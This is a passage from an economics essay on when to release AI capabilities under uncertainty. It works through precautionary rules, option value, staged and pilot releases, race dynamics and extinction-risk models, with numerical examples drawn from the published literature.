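Under an ordinary analysis, the planner rejects the study because it seems to leave them 0.3 worse off and reveal nothing useful. The strong form also rules it out, since a bad finding would leave the planner 0.3 worse off than doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin call this result "somewhat perverse". The modified form allows the study because the planner can still withhold the capability afterwards, which limits the loss to 0.3. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better than the strong one whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. With these numbers, it does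 better as long as the chance of a hazard is below 70%.

The size of the surprise also matters. If the hidden hazard raised the damage to 60 instead of 200, releasing without a study would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = +0.7, which is better than following either form of the rule. A history of unpleasant surprises therefore justifies precaution only if the surprises are bad enough to outweigh the known benefits.

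The example also assumes that the study always finds the hazard. If it found only half of such hazards, studying and then releasing would be worth 0.9 − 0.05 × 30 − 0.3 = −0.9, and the strong form would be best. The study has to find at least 80% of hidden hazards to be worth relying on. That is a demanding standard for AI, because tests before release often fail to predict what happens afterwards.

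### Who has to show what

A developer may get most of the benefit of a release while others suffer the damage. If the regulator approves anything without a known problem, the developer has no reason to pay for a study that could only lead to rejection. But if the regulator rejects anything that nobody has studied, the developer will pay for a study when it expects approval to be worth more than the study costs. Grant and Quiggin therefore interpret the precautionary principle as placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the project.

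*Regulating AI* (2026) found that US state committees mostly presented AI as unavoidable in their policy reports and asked how to reduce its risks. Their discussions began after companies had deployed AI widely. The paper mentions the precautionary principle as an alternative that would shift the burden to those promoting the technology.

No developer can prove that a capability holds no surprises, so requiring such proof would amount to banning new capabilities. A developer can show that it searched thoroughly for unexpected effects or that a fallback would limit the damage, but nobody can calculate how much searching is enough. *A preference model for choice subject to surprise* (Grant and Quiggin, 2014) explains that working out the benefit of considering more possibilities would require considering them first. Regulators will have to use their judgement to decide how much searching to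 require, and they may find it easier to check that a fallback works than that a search was thorough.

### The charge of paralysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that every course of action carries some risk, so a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulation and inaction. In a passage that Grant and Quiggin quote, he concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all", and he recommends ordinary risk analysis instead.

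Their version avoids this problem in principle. It allows options with well-understood risks, even large ones, and rules out only those open to unfavourable surprises. It also applies only where a secure option exists, so it never forbids everything. Ordinary risk analysis can't replace it, because that analysis omits the outcomes the principle is meant to guard against.

But the reply works only if there is a secure option, and withholding an AI capability may not be one, though the invented case assumed it was. If a company withholds the capability, a rival may release a more dangerous version, attackers may exploit flaws that the capability would have helped defenders fix, or the model may cause harm inside the company. If every option could have unforeseen bad effects, the strong form gives no guidance, and Sunstein's objection largely stands.

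The planner then has to compare the possible surprises on each side. In the earlier minimax-regret example, release could be up to 100 worse than withholding if something else happened. If withholding could be more than 100 worse than release, the same rule would favour release. A regulator who argues for precaution should therefore consider what might go wrong if the capability is withheld as carefully as what might go wrong if it is released.

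### Whether surprises are mostly bad

Grant and Quiggin limit their argument to "domains of unfavorable surprises", such as poorly understood environmental and health risks. They contrast these with scientific research, whose purpose is to find the unexpected. They do not measure how often surprises are good or bad in either area. An AI capability can belong to both, since the same model may help discover medicines and have unknown effects on its users' mental health.

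Unforeseen effects can be good or bad. Steele and Stefánsson describe how Australia released a moth in the 1920s to control an invasive cactus. The moth controlled the cactus, but other introductions of this sort ended badly. The people who decided to build Iceland's first hydropower plant, in 1904, were unaware of one of the best reasons to build it, which was that burning coal was warming the climate. Such cases are easy to find but hard to count fairly, because people complain and sue over harms but soon take unexpected benefits for granted.

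Even a fair count of good and bad surprises would not show whether their average effect is good, because the average also depends on their size. If 90% of surprises are worth +5 and 10% are worth −100, most are good but the average is −5.5. The average can also be positive when most surprises are bad. For example, it is +2.5 if 70% are worth −5 and 30% are worth +20.

Unforeseen effects are more likely to be harmful in some cases than in others. Developers have good reason to list benefits, because they advertise them, so the effects missing from their lists are more likely to be harms. But users often find new uses for a product, keep the ones that work and drop the rest. This makes surprises more favourable on average, but only when the effects fall on the users themselves and they eventually notice them. The case for precaution is therefore stronger for a companion chatbot that may gradually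 change how people treat one another than for a tool whose mistakes its users can easily see.

### Unforeseen benefits

Grant and Quiggin's 2014 model allows for good surprises as well as bad ones, but gives priority to the bad ones. An option ranks above a guarantee of the best known outcome if its unforeseen consequences could only be good, but below a guarantee of the worst known outcome if it has any appreciable exposure to bad ones, even if good ones are also possible. In the invented case, a planner with these preferences would rather accept a certain −35 than release a capability that might have an unforeseen bad effect, however large its unforeseen benefits.

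This ranking is consistent, but it is far too extreme for most AI releases, which could have unforeseen effects of both kinds. The model's weaker precautionary rule is easier to accept because it allows options that might have unforeseen effects, if the planner can be sure that any loss will be no worse than the worst known outcome. A hosted AI model with a reliable shut-off might meet this condition, but one with published weights probably would not, because the developer cannot recall it.

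A policy of precaution also makes it harder to learn about unforeseen benefits. If a regulator approves a harmful capability, the harm may eventually become visible. But if a regulator always withholds capabilities of a certain kind, each year without a disaster seems to confirm that withholding them was right, although there might have been no disaster if they had been released.

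## The value of waiting when a release cannot be undone

Grant and Quiggin base their case for precaution on outcomes that the planner cannot list. Economists have an older argument for caution that applies even when the planner can list every outcome. If nobody can reverse a release, and we may soon learn more about its effects, waiting can be better even when releasing now has a positive expected value.

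Arrow and Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. A government that preserves a wilderness can still build on it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has built. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in much the same position, because it cannot recall them once they are public.

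### Deriving the option value

In the invented case, a period of full release is worth 10 if the capability is harmless and −35 if it is harmful, which averages 1 when the probability of harm is 0.2. Now suppose that nobody can withdraw a first-period release in the second period. Releasing now is then worth

2 × 1 = 2.

A planner who waits gets nothing in the first period. Suppose that by the second period researchers have found out whether the capability is harmful, without anyone having used it. The planner then releases it only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth

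0 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

If no news arrives, the planner faces the same odds as before, but with only one period left. Waiting is then worth 0 + 1 = 1.

The option value is the difference in value between the two kinds of waiting, 8 − 1 = 7. Economists often call this the quasi-option value, to distinguish it from other option values. A perfect test before release was worth the same, because it too would stop the planner from releasing a harmful capability. The planner does not have to be averse to risk for waiting to have this value, because the calculation uses only expected welfare.

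*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains how to use this figure in the decision. Waiting without news is worth 1, because the planner can still release late. The news adds 7, so the planner should compare a total of 8 with the 2 from releasing now. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, defined option value differently, as the best result when postponement is possible minus the best result of a now-or-never choice. Here that is 8 − 2 = 6, which is the most a planner should give up for the right to postpone.

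| Probability of harm | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, irreversibly | 11 | 2 | −7 |
| Wait, and the truth becomes known | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Wait, and no news arrives | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Option value (Arrow, Fisher and Henry) | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Option value (Dixit and Pindyck) | 0 | 6 | 7 |

When the probability of harm is 10%, the first kind of option value is still positive, but the planner should release at once because waiting gives up a first period worth 5.5. Releasing and waiting are equally good at 12.5%. If the choice were now or never, the planner would release at any probability below about 22%. Between 12.5% and about 22%, the planner should wait even though a release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

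The OECD says the argument needs uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn together. In the example, if the truth has only a probability *r* of becoming known, waiting is worth 1 + 7*r*, which is more than the 2 from releasing now when *r* is above one in seven. Irreversibility can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the truth is certain to become known whether or not the planner releases, but there is a probability *s* that a release proves impossible to withdraw. Releasing now is then worth 9 − 7*s* and waiting is worth 8, so waiting is better when *s* is above one in seven.

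Both calculations assume that the news can arrive without a release, so these low thresholds may make the case for waiting look stronger than it is. The economist Joshua Gans has replied that people learn about many harms only through use. If so, *r* may be close to zero.

### When better information calls for less caution

Expecting to learn more does not always mean a planner should be more cautious now. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, noted that some of the results change when a project can be any size instead of all or nothing. In 1980, Larry Epstein found the general condition under which expecting to learn more does call for more caution, and Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, build on it.

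Let *p* be the probability that the planner will later assign to harm, and let *D*(*p*) be the extra welfare in the second period from having released in the first. (If the planner can choose the size of the release, *D* is the extra welfare from having released slightly more.) Better information spreads out the possible values of *p* without changing their average. Epstein's condition is that *D* is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. Better information then always justifies a smaller release now, because spreading out *p* lowers the average of *D*. If the graph bends upwards, better information justifies a larger release.

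In the running example, a planner who released early cannot undo it and gets 10 − 45*p*, while one who waited can choose between that and 0. So *D*(*p*) is 10 − 45*p* when that is negative and 0 otherwise, which is concave. Without news, *p* stays at 0.2 and *D* is 0. If the truth becomes known, *D* is 0 with probability 0.8 and −35 with probability 0.2, an average of −7. The prospect of news therefore lowers the value of an early release relative to waiting by 7, the same option value as before.

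*D* may not be concave when today's use has lasting effects. Gollier and colleagues model a product whose harm builds up, like a pollutant's, because part of what people use now still does damage later. Some effects of AI might work this way, for example if relying on an AI tutor weakened skills that students needed years afterwards.

The prospect of better information then has two opposing effects on how much people use today. They can expect to be better off because they will be able to adjust their later use to the facts, so they worry less about using more now. But their later use will also vary more with the news, which makes the future riskier from today's point of view. Prudent people prepare for a riskier future by using less now.

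Which effect is stronger depends on the shape of the utility function *v*. Risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how strongly people save in response to a riskier future. When the risk is small, or the damage has only two possible levels, better information reduces current use if *P* is greater than 2*A* and increases it if *P* is smaller. For the standard function *v*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures aversion to risk,

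*A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*,

so *P* exceeds 2*A* only if γ is below 1.

Gollier and colleagues give a numerical example with two equally likely levels of damage. They compare current use when no news is expected with current use when news will shift the odds to 70:30 in one direction or the other. When γ is 0.5, the prospect of news cuts current use from 10 units to 4. If people also cannot remove what has already built up, it falls below 2. When γ is 2, the prospect of news increases current use but irreversibility reduces it, so the net effect can be a rise or a fall. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle which case applies.

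When a release is all-or-nothing and nobody can withdraw it, expecting to know more later is usually an additional reason for caution now. Gollier and Treich are right that the economic basis for this extra caution is weak if a capability's use can be scaled up and down but its effects linger. That does not weaken the case for caution based on the harm itself.

### Valuing flexibility without listing the reasons

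Calculating the option value of 7 required knowing the harm and its probability. A planner who suspects that the list of harms is incomplete needs another way to value keeping an option open, and the economist David Kreps provided one in 1979. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) explains his method with the example of someone who must decide today which menu they will order dinner from in a few months.

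If this person is sure they will want fish, a menu with fish and steak is no better than one with only fish. If they prefer the longer menu to either dish alone, they must be unsure what they will want. Kreps showed that, under mild conditions, such a person acts as if the value of a menu *M* were

*V*(*M*) = Σₛ max *U*(*b*, *s*), taking the best option *b* in *M* for each *s*.

Each *s* is a way the person might later rank the options, and *U* combines how much they would then value an option with how likely they are to have that ranking. Nobody has to say what would cause the change of mind.

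An irreversible release leaves a menu with one option, "release", while waiting leaves two, "release" and "withhold". Suppose the planner thinks that release will later seem worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −35 with probability 0.2, and that withholding is worth 0 either way. Weighted by probability, the one-option menu is worth 8 − 7 = 1. The two-option menu is worth 8 + 0 = 8, because the planner can withhold if release seems bad. The difference is 7, as before, although this time the planner has not specified whether the trouble would be fraud, emotional dependence or something nobody has imagined.

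The planner still has to supply the weights, though. Kreps's formula represents a preference for flexibility that someone already has, and does not show how strong that preference should be. An observer also cannot work out from the formula what the person expects. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who ranks menus drawn from three items only by how many items they contain, and show that two quite different sets of later preferences would produce this ranking. They prove that the set becomes unique if menus can include lotteries and the later preferences follow expected utility. They leave open whether people who choose this way foresee their later preferences or only act as if they did.

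Kreps also assumed that a longer menu is never worse. Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption because people sometimes want to limit their own options, for strategic reasons or to avoid temptation. A developer that waits can still release, and investors or competitors may press it to do so whatever the research shows. If the developer is sure to give in, waiting is worth 1 instead of 8. At a 0.3 probability of harm, giving in is worth −3.5, so the developer would do better to commit itself to never releasing.

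### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea of waiting to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that they harmed learning.

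Let *p* be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so *p* falls at the rate λ*p*(1 − *p*). In the paper's example, *p* starts at 20% and λ is 5%. After 10 years without a disaster, *p* is about 13%, after 20 it is 8%, and after 40 it is 3%. Society learns this at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology.

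Now take a single sector. Let *O* and *N* be its output with the old and the new technology, growing at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ. Let *d* be the damage from a disaster as a multiple of *N*, η the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and ρ the discount rate. If *d* is at least 1, the sector should adopt the new technology when

*N* − *O* > *p*λη × [ *O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ].

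The left side is this year's gain from adopting. On the right, *p*λη is the yearly probability that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot return to the old technology. The bracket is the present value of the loss if that happens, which is the old technology's forgone output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

As years pass without a disaster, *p* falls and the gap between *N* and *O* widens in favor of *N*. Sectors should therefore adopt one after another, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% from the old technology, a 50% chance of being trapped, and values of *d* from 1 to 5. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

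A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. The other reason is that growth of 3.8% nearly cancels out discounting of 4%, so a permanent loss that starts at a given size counts for seven times as much as it does with growth of 2.6%. The gains count for more too, but most of them lie so far in the future that a delay of a few years reduces their total value only slightly.

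Faster growth can call for earlier adoption in some sectors and later adoption in others. With these figures, the condition implies that the safest sector should wait about 18 years before adopting if growth is at the lower rate, but only 9 if it is at the higher one. The most dangerous sector should wait about 43 years at the lower rate and 59 at the higher.

The result depends heavily on damage growing with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that faster growth instead speeds up adoption if damage stays at a fixed level or is smaller than the technology's output. They think growing damage fits AI better. This view is convincing for fraud and cyberattacks, where a more capable model is a better tool for the attacker, but less convincing for harms such as students' loss of skills.

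A year without apparent harm is also reassuring only if people would notice a disaster. If the harm developed slowly, society might keep adopting the technology after the damage had begun. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might teach society about misuse, a possibility their model leaves out.

### What people lose by waiting

The OECD notes that precautions can cause irreversible losses too. Someone who buys specialised equipment to control pollution, and then learns that the pollution is harmless, may be unable to get the money back. Delaying an AI capability can also cause permanent losses, for example if a patient dies waiting for a treatment that the capability would have helped to find. In the running example, waiting for the truth is worth 6 more than releasing now, so waiting remains better as long as the delay causes less than 6 in further losses.

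With the most advanced AI, the possible losses on both sides are enormous. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares faster economic growth with the risk of human extinction. In the simpler of two models, society uses an AI for some number of years. Consumption grows at a rate *g* during that time, and there is a yearly probability *h* that everyone dies. Society should keep using the AI until

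*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*h*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer. If *g* is 10% and *h* is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If *h* is 2%, the right side is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start.

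How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on γ. When γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk.

In the richer model, society chooses once between using AI permanently and never using it, and faces the whole risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

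| What AI brings if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, the benefit of consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little for people who are already rich. The benefit of longer lives is not limited in this way. The choice of γ complicates any general argument for caution. With a γ of 2, a planner should accept little risk of extinction for the sake of growth, but in the model of Gollier and colleagues, the same γ makes the prospect of better information a reason to use more now.

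Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a six-month pause to the simpler model, assuming AI raises growth to 30%. The pause reduces the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. But the largest gain, 3.27% of the value of the future, is several times the losses in the other cases, which are around 0.4%.

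Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that delay is costly. He considers only people who are alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, might defeat ageing and raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching still increases their life expectancy when

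(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out waiting. Bostrom then models waiting, with a risk that falls as safety research advances. The best delay is usually zero when the initial risk is low and a few years when it is higher. It is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if there is hardly any. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

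A delay can be worthwhile even if many people die during it. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. If the launch is delayed a year, about 0.8% of people miss their 80% chance of a much longer life. Counting only that chance, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Giving weight to future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves aside, would strengthen the case for waiting if extinction would prevent them from existing.

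### Rivals who release anyway

A developer may also doubt that waiting will achieve anything, because a rival could release something similar in the meantime. Suppose that if the developer waits, there is a probability *r* that a rival immediately releases an identical capability that nobody can withdraw. Society then gets the same 2 as if the developer had released it. Waiting is therefore worth

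8 × (1 − *r*) + 2*r* = 8 − 6*r*,

which is never below 2. The rival makes waiting less valuable but gives the developer no reason to go first, at least not one based on society's welfare.

The answer can change if the rival's version is more dangerous. Suppose it has a 0.4 probability of harm, which makes it worth 2 × (10 − 18) = −16, and the developer could keep it off the market by releasing first. Waiting is now worth 8 − 24*r*, so the developer should release if *r* is above 25%. The second assumption is demanding. If the rival will release its version regardless, going first does not prevent the harm and may even encourage the rival to hurry.

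There are reasons to expect *r* to be high. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier launches than would be best for humanity, so rivals may launch when a planner would still wait. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* adds that if AI starts to sharply speed up its own development, the first company to reach that point could gain an overwhelming lead, which would increase the pressure to race.

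An agreement between rivals could lower *r*. Ord, a philosopher, thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the dangers visible in existing systems. Even a partial agreement could make waiting the better choice. With the more dangerous rival, reducing *r* from 50% to 20% raises the value of waiting from −4 to 3.2, while releasing first is still worth 2.

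## Learning about harms by releasing to some users

The figures that most strongly favoured waiting depended on the assumption that research could uncover the harm while nobody used the capability. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) doubts that this holds for many effects of AI. He was responding partly to a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and partly to Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption.

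Gans uses the term lab learning for learning that does not require anyone to use the product. It works well for drugs and buildings, because a drug that damages the liver in a trial will also do so outside it. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A chatbot may at first make school assessment harder and discourage students, then later give them personal teaching they never had. The outcome depends on how teachers, employers and classmates react, and no laboratory includes them. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

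The alternative is learning by deployment, where information comes only from people using the capability. If this is the only way to learn, a pause produces no new information.

### Releasing in order to find out

Suppose that a period of full use reveals for certain whether the capability is harmful, and that the developer can then withdraw it. If the probability of harm is *p*, the first period is worth 10 − 45*p*. In the second, people keep using the capability only if it is harmless, which is worth 10(1 − *p*). The total is

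(10 − 45*p*) + 10(1 − *p*) = 20 − 55*p*.

Full release has an expected value of 9 when *p* is 0.2 and 3.5 when *p* is 0.3. In the second case, the planner expects to lose 3.5 in the first period but should release anyway, because the knowledge gained is worth 7. Full release is better than withholding at any probability below about 36%, whereas a planner with a single now-or-never choice would release only below about 22%. The main result in Gans is that when only use reveals harm and the developer can reverse the release, the chance to learn is a reason to go faster.

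It is not necessarily a reason to release to everyone, though. If a release to 10% of users also revealed the truth, the benefit and harm in the first period would be a tenth as large, and the second period would be the same as before. The total would be 0.1 + 8 = 8.1 when *p* is 0.2, and −0.35 + 7 = 6.65 when *p* is 0.3. So the limited release is slightly worse than a full one in the first case, because the people kept out could expect to gain from the capability, and much better in the second, because they could expect to lose.

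Gans assumes that small releases are much less informative than this. In his model, the probability of detecting a harmful capability equals the share of people who use it, so releasing to 10% of people exposes only one harmful capability in ten.

| Probability of harm | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, which reveals the truth | 9 | 3.5 |
| 10% release, if it reveals the truth | 8.1 | 6.65 |
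| 10% release, if it exposes one harmful capability in ten | 1.8 | −0.35 |
| Wait, and no news arrives | 1 | 0 |

Under Gans's assumption, the planner should release to everyone or to nobody. Even a release to half of all users is worth exactly 0 when *p* is 0.3, because the value of what the planner learns equals the harm the release causes.

The choice between a limited and a full release therefore depends on what share of harmful capabilities the limited release would expose. When *p* is 0.3, a 10% release is better than withholding if it would expose at least 37% of them, and better than full release if it would expose at least 70%. Both figures seem achievable for a product with many millions of users, because a harm that affects one user in a thousand is almost as likely to appear among a tenth of them as among all of them. Gans's assumption fits harms that depend on how widely people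 have adopted the capability.

### If nobody can undo the release

Irreversibility makes the result more mixed. Suppose a release to a share *x* of users is permanent, and the planner can only decide in the second period whether to widen it. If a harmful capability again reveals itself with probability *x*, the total value is

(1 + *x*)(10 − 45*p*) + 35*p* × *x*(1 − *x*).

The first term is the value of releasing to some people now and to everyone later, regardless of what happens to the first users. The second is the loss avoided when a problem appears among the first users in time to protect the rest.

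When *p* is 0.2, the best first step is to release to about 57% of users, which is worth 3.3, compared with 2 for full release and 1 for waiting. When *p* is 0.25, a planner who could learn nothing would withhold, but a permanent release to about 43% of users is worth 0.36. Learning by deployment therefore makes an optimistic planner release more slowly and can make a pessimistic one release sooner. When *p* is 0.3, the planner should withhold, because the early harm outweighs the value of what the planner would learn.

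These calculations apply only to a release that is permanent for the users who receive the capability but doesn't spread it to anyone else. Releasing a chatbot to a few school districts that rebuild their teaching around it might fit this description. Publishing model weights does not, because anyone can copy them.

Gans also considers spending on ways to limit the harm, such as retraining for displaced workers or tools against misinformation. Such spending can partly replace learning, because a government that has prepared well for a harm has less reason to rush a release to find out whether the harm is real. In the example, if the spending cut the harm from 45 to 20, finding out would be worth 2 instead of 7 when *p* is 0.2.

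### How many users to include

A planner who chooses a limited release still has to decide how large to make it. Guerreiro and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *m* be the number of test users and κ the smallest number that makes learning certain. Below κ, the probability of learning anything is

π(*m*) = (*m*/κ)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. Each additional user then teaches less than the one before. If α is 0.5, a quarter of κ is enough for a 50% chance of learning.

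Let *c* be the expected net loss from each test user and *G* the expected later gain per person from having the information, in a population of *N*. One more test user costs *c* and raises the probability of learning by π′(*m*), which is worth π′(*m*)*GN*. The planner should keep adding users until the two are equal. Guerreiro and colleagues define an information benefit-cost ratio, Λ, which is simply *G*/*c* if both periods count equally. The best test size is then

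*m* = κ × (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

or κ if that is smaller, because nobody learns more from a test beyond κ.

If the population is 100 million, κ is 10 million, α is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, and its square is 0.25. The planner should therefore include 2.5 million users, which gives a 50% chance of learning. The table compares this with other test sizes, assuming that each test user causes a net loss of 10 and the information is worth 1 to each person.

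| Test users | Chance of learning | Value of information | Loss during the test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32% | 32 million | 10 million | 22 million |
| 2.5 million | 50% | 50 million | 25 million | 25 million |
| 5 million | 71% | 71 million | 50 million | 21 million |
| 10 million | 100% | 100 million | 100 million | 0 |

A test large enough to guarantee an answer sometimes does as much harm as the answer is worth, but not always. In the running example with a 0.3 probability of harm, the information is worth 7 and a full period of use loses 3.5, a ratio of 2. With the same *N*, κ and α, the formula reaches its upper limit of 10 million, a tenth of the population. This is the 10% release, which is worth 6.65.

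In the paper's second proposition, the planner releases to everyone at once if expected harm is no greater than the benefit. Otherwise the planner always tests on somebody, however bad the odds, because the first few users sharply raise the chance of learning and can do little harm together. The conclusion that the planner should always test requires harm to stay in proportion to the number of users, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that a fixed cost of testing would make some capabilities not worth testing at all. The conclusion also fails if the first release is irreversible. They represent that case by giving the later period no weight, so information has no use and the planner only compares expected benefit with expected harm.

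### Why developers test too widely

The first proposition describes an unregulated developer, which follows the same formula with a higher ratio for two reasons. The developer bears only a small part of the harm to others, so it counts less harm from each test user than society does. Developers in the model are also more optimistic than the public, so they expect to profit from the capability later in more cases.

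Suppose each test user gains 10 and causes expected harm of 20, which is the net loss of 10 used in the table. A developer that takes only 15 of that harm into account sees a loss of 5. Even if it values the information no more than the planner does, its ratio is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and it tests on 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. The extra users use up the entire net value of 25 million. If the developer takes less than 10 of the harm into account, it sees no loss and releases to everyone. The gap grows when users overlook harm to themselves. (The paper goes on to compare taxes with compulsory tests as remedies.)

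In the model, the chance of learning about harm depends only on the number of users, and whatever the test reveals becomes public. A real developer also decides how hard to look for harm and how much to publish, so it could test on too many people and still learn too little. A regulator that only limited the number of users would reduce the exposure without making the developer look harder or publish more.

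### Uncertainty can favour a pilot

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) shows that uncertainty, which people often treat as a reason to wait, can also be a reason to run a small trial. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, models a company that can install an AI system at once, run a pilot, or wait to see how good future systems are. Installing a system has a large cost that the company can't recover. A pilot costs less, teaches the company how to use AI, and leaves it free to stop there.

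If forecasts of future AI become more spread out around the same average, the value of immediate installation does not change. Waiting and piloting become more valuable, because the company can proceed if the outcome is good and abandon the plan if it is bad. In one of the paper's examples, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate installation −0.098.

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about harm. Suppose the running example had a 10% chance of a harm of 90 instead of a 20% chance of 45. Expected harm is 9 in both cases, so an irreversible full release is still worth 2. But a reversible 10% release that reveals the truth is worth 9.1 instead of 8.1. If the harm were certain to be 9, the same release would be worth only 1.1, because there would be nothing to learn.

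But uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot. Tewari proves that a pilot beats waiting only if the value of what it teaches outweighs the losses from running it. If outside researchers will discover whether the capability is harmful anyway, releasing to 10% of users at a 0.3 probability of harm is worth 6.65, while waiting is worth 7. If nobody will discover this without a release, waiting is worth nothing. Crouzet and Eberly (2026) make a similar point about research spending in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*. A drug company can learn whether a drug works only by running trials, and it can abandon the drug if they fail, so greater uncertainty can increase its investment.

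For AI, the weak assumption is that the pilot's possible losses are small. Tewari's company can lose no more than the price of its pilot, but somebody might steal a model during a limited release, or use it to attack people outside the trial. If even a 10% release caused the full harm of 90, the value of that release would fall from 9.1 to 1, which is no better than waiting and learning nothing.

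### Leaving the experiment to others

Several developers or countries can learn from the same test, so each has a reason to let another go first. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies people who can each try an option of unknown quality and watch the others' results. The information is a public good, so people experiment too little, which Bolton and Harris call the free-rider effect.

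Suppose the capability has a 0.3 probability of harm and ten countries have equal numbers of users. One country could host the 10% release, with an expected loss of 0.35, and all ten would share equally in information worth 7. The host would gain 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, but each of the others would gain 0.7 because they would bear none of the loss, so every country would prefer that another host the release. With more than twenty countries, each one's share of the benefit would be below 0.35, and none would host the release out of self-interest, although the world would still gain 6.65.

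Bolton and Harris also found an encouragement effect, which works against free-riding. A party has a reason to start sooner if its results might persuade others to experiment later, because it will learn from their experiments too. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) examines this effect for technologies whose faults show up as occasional failures. One example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery, which Airbus dropped from its A350 after fires on Boeing's 787. In the paper's model, each day without a failure makes everyone a little more confident. A pioneer who continues when others would have stopped may therefore persuade them to join, if nothing goes wrong. People are willing to experiment at worse odds when others are present than they would accept alone, but free-riding is still stronger overall.

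Free-riding is a problem only when the experiment is expected to cause a net loss. If the probability of harm is 0.2, everyone gains from using the capability immediately, so nobody has a reason to wait. Free-riding also depends on who bears the loss. A careful government that protects its own citizens may well wait for evidence from abroad, but a company has much less reason to wait if it earns revenue from early users while other people suffer most of the harm.

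Bonatti and Hörner (2017) studied a case where everyone sees the failures, and found that welfare is higher when people can also see how much others have experimented. For a limited release, this means publishing how many people used the capability and for how long. A rival or regulator that hears of no incidents learns little if it doesn't know whether a thousand people used the capability or a million.

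### What a clean result leaves open

Even with that information, the absence of incidents rules out less than it might seem to. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a simple rule that drug regulators use. If none of *n* people suffers a certain harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/*n*. This is because a harm with frequency *q* has a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of producing no cases among *n* people, and that chance is 5% when *q* is close to 3/*n*.

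If a limited release to 100,000 users reveals no cases of a harm, the harm could still affect 3 in 100,000 users, or 30,000 people among a billion users. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in a million, a developer needs about 3 million users.

The rule also assumes that the developer would notice a case of harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they studied and for how long. A developer that relies on complaints will miss problems that users do not connect with the product.

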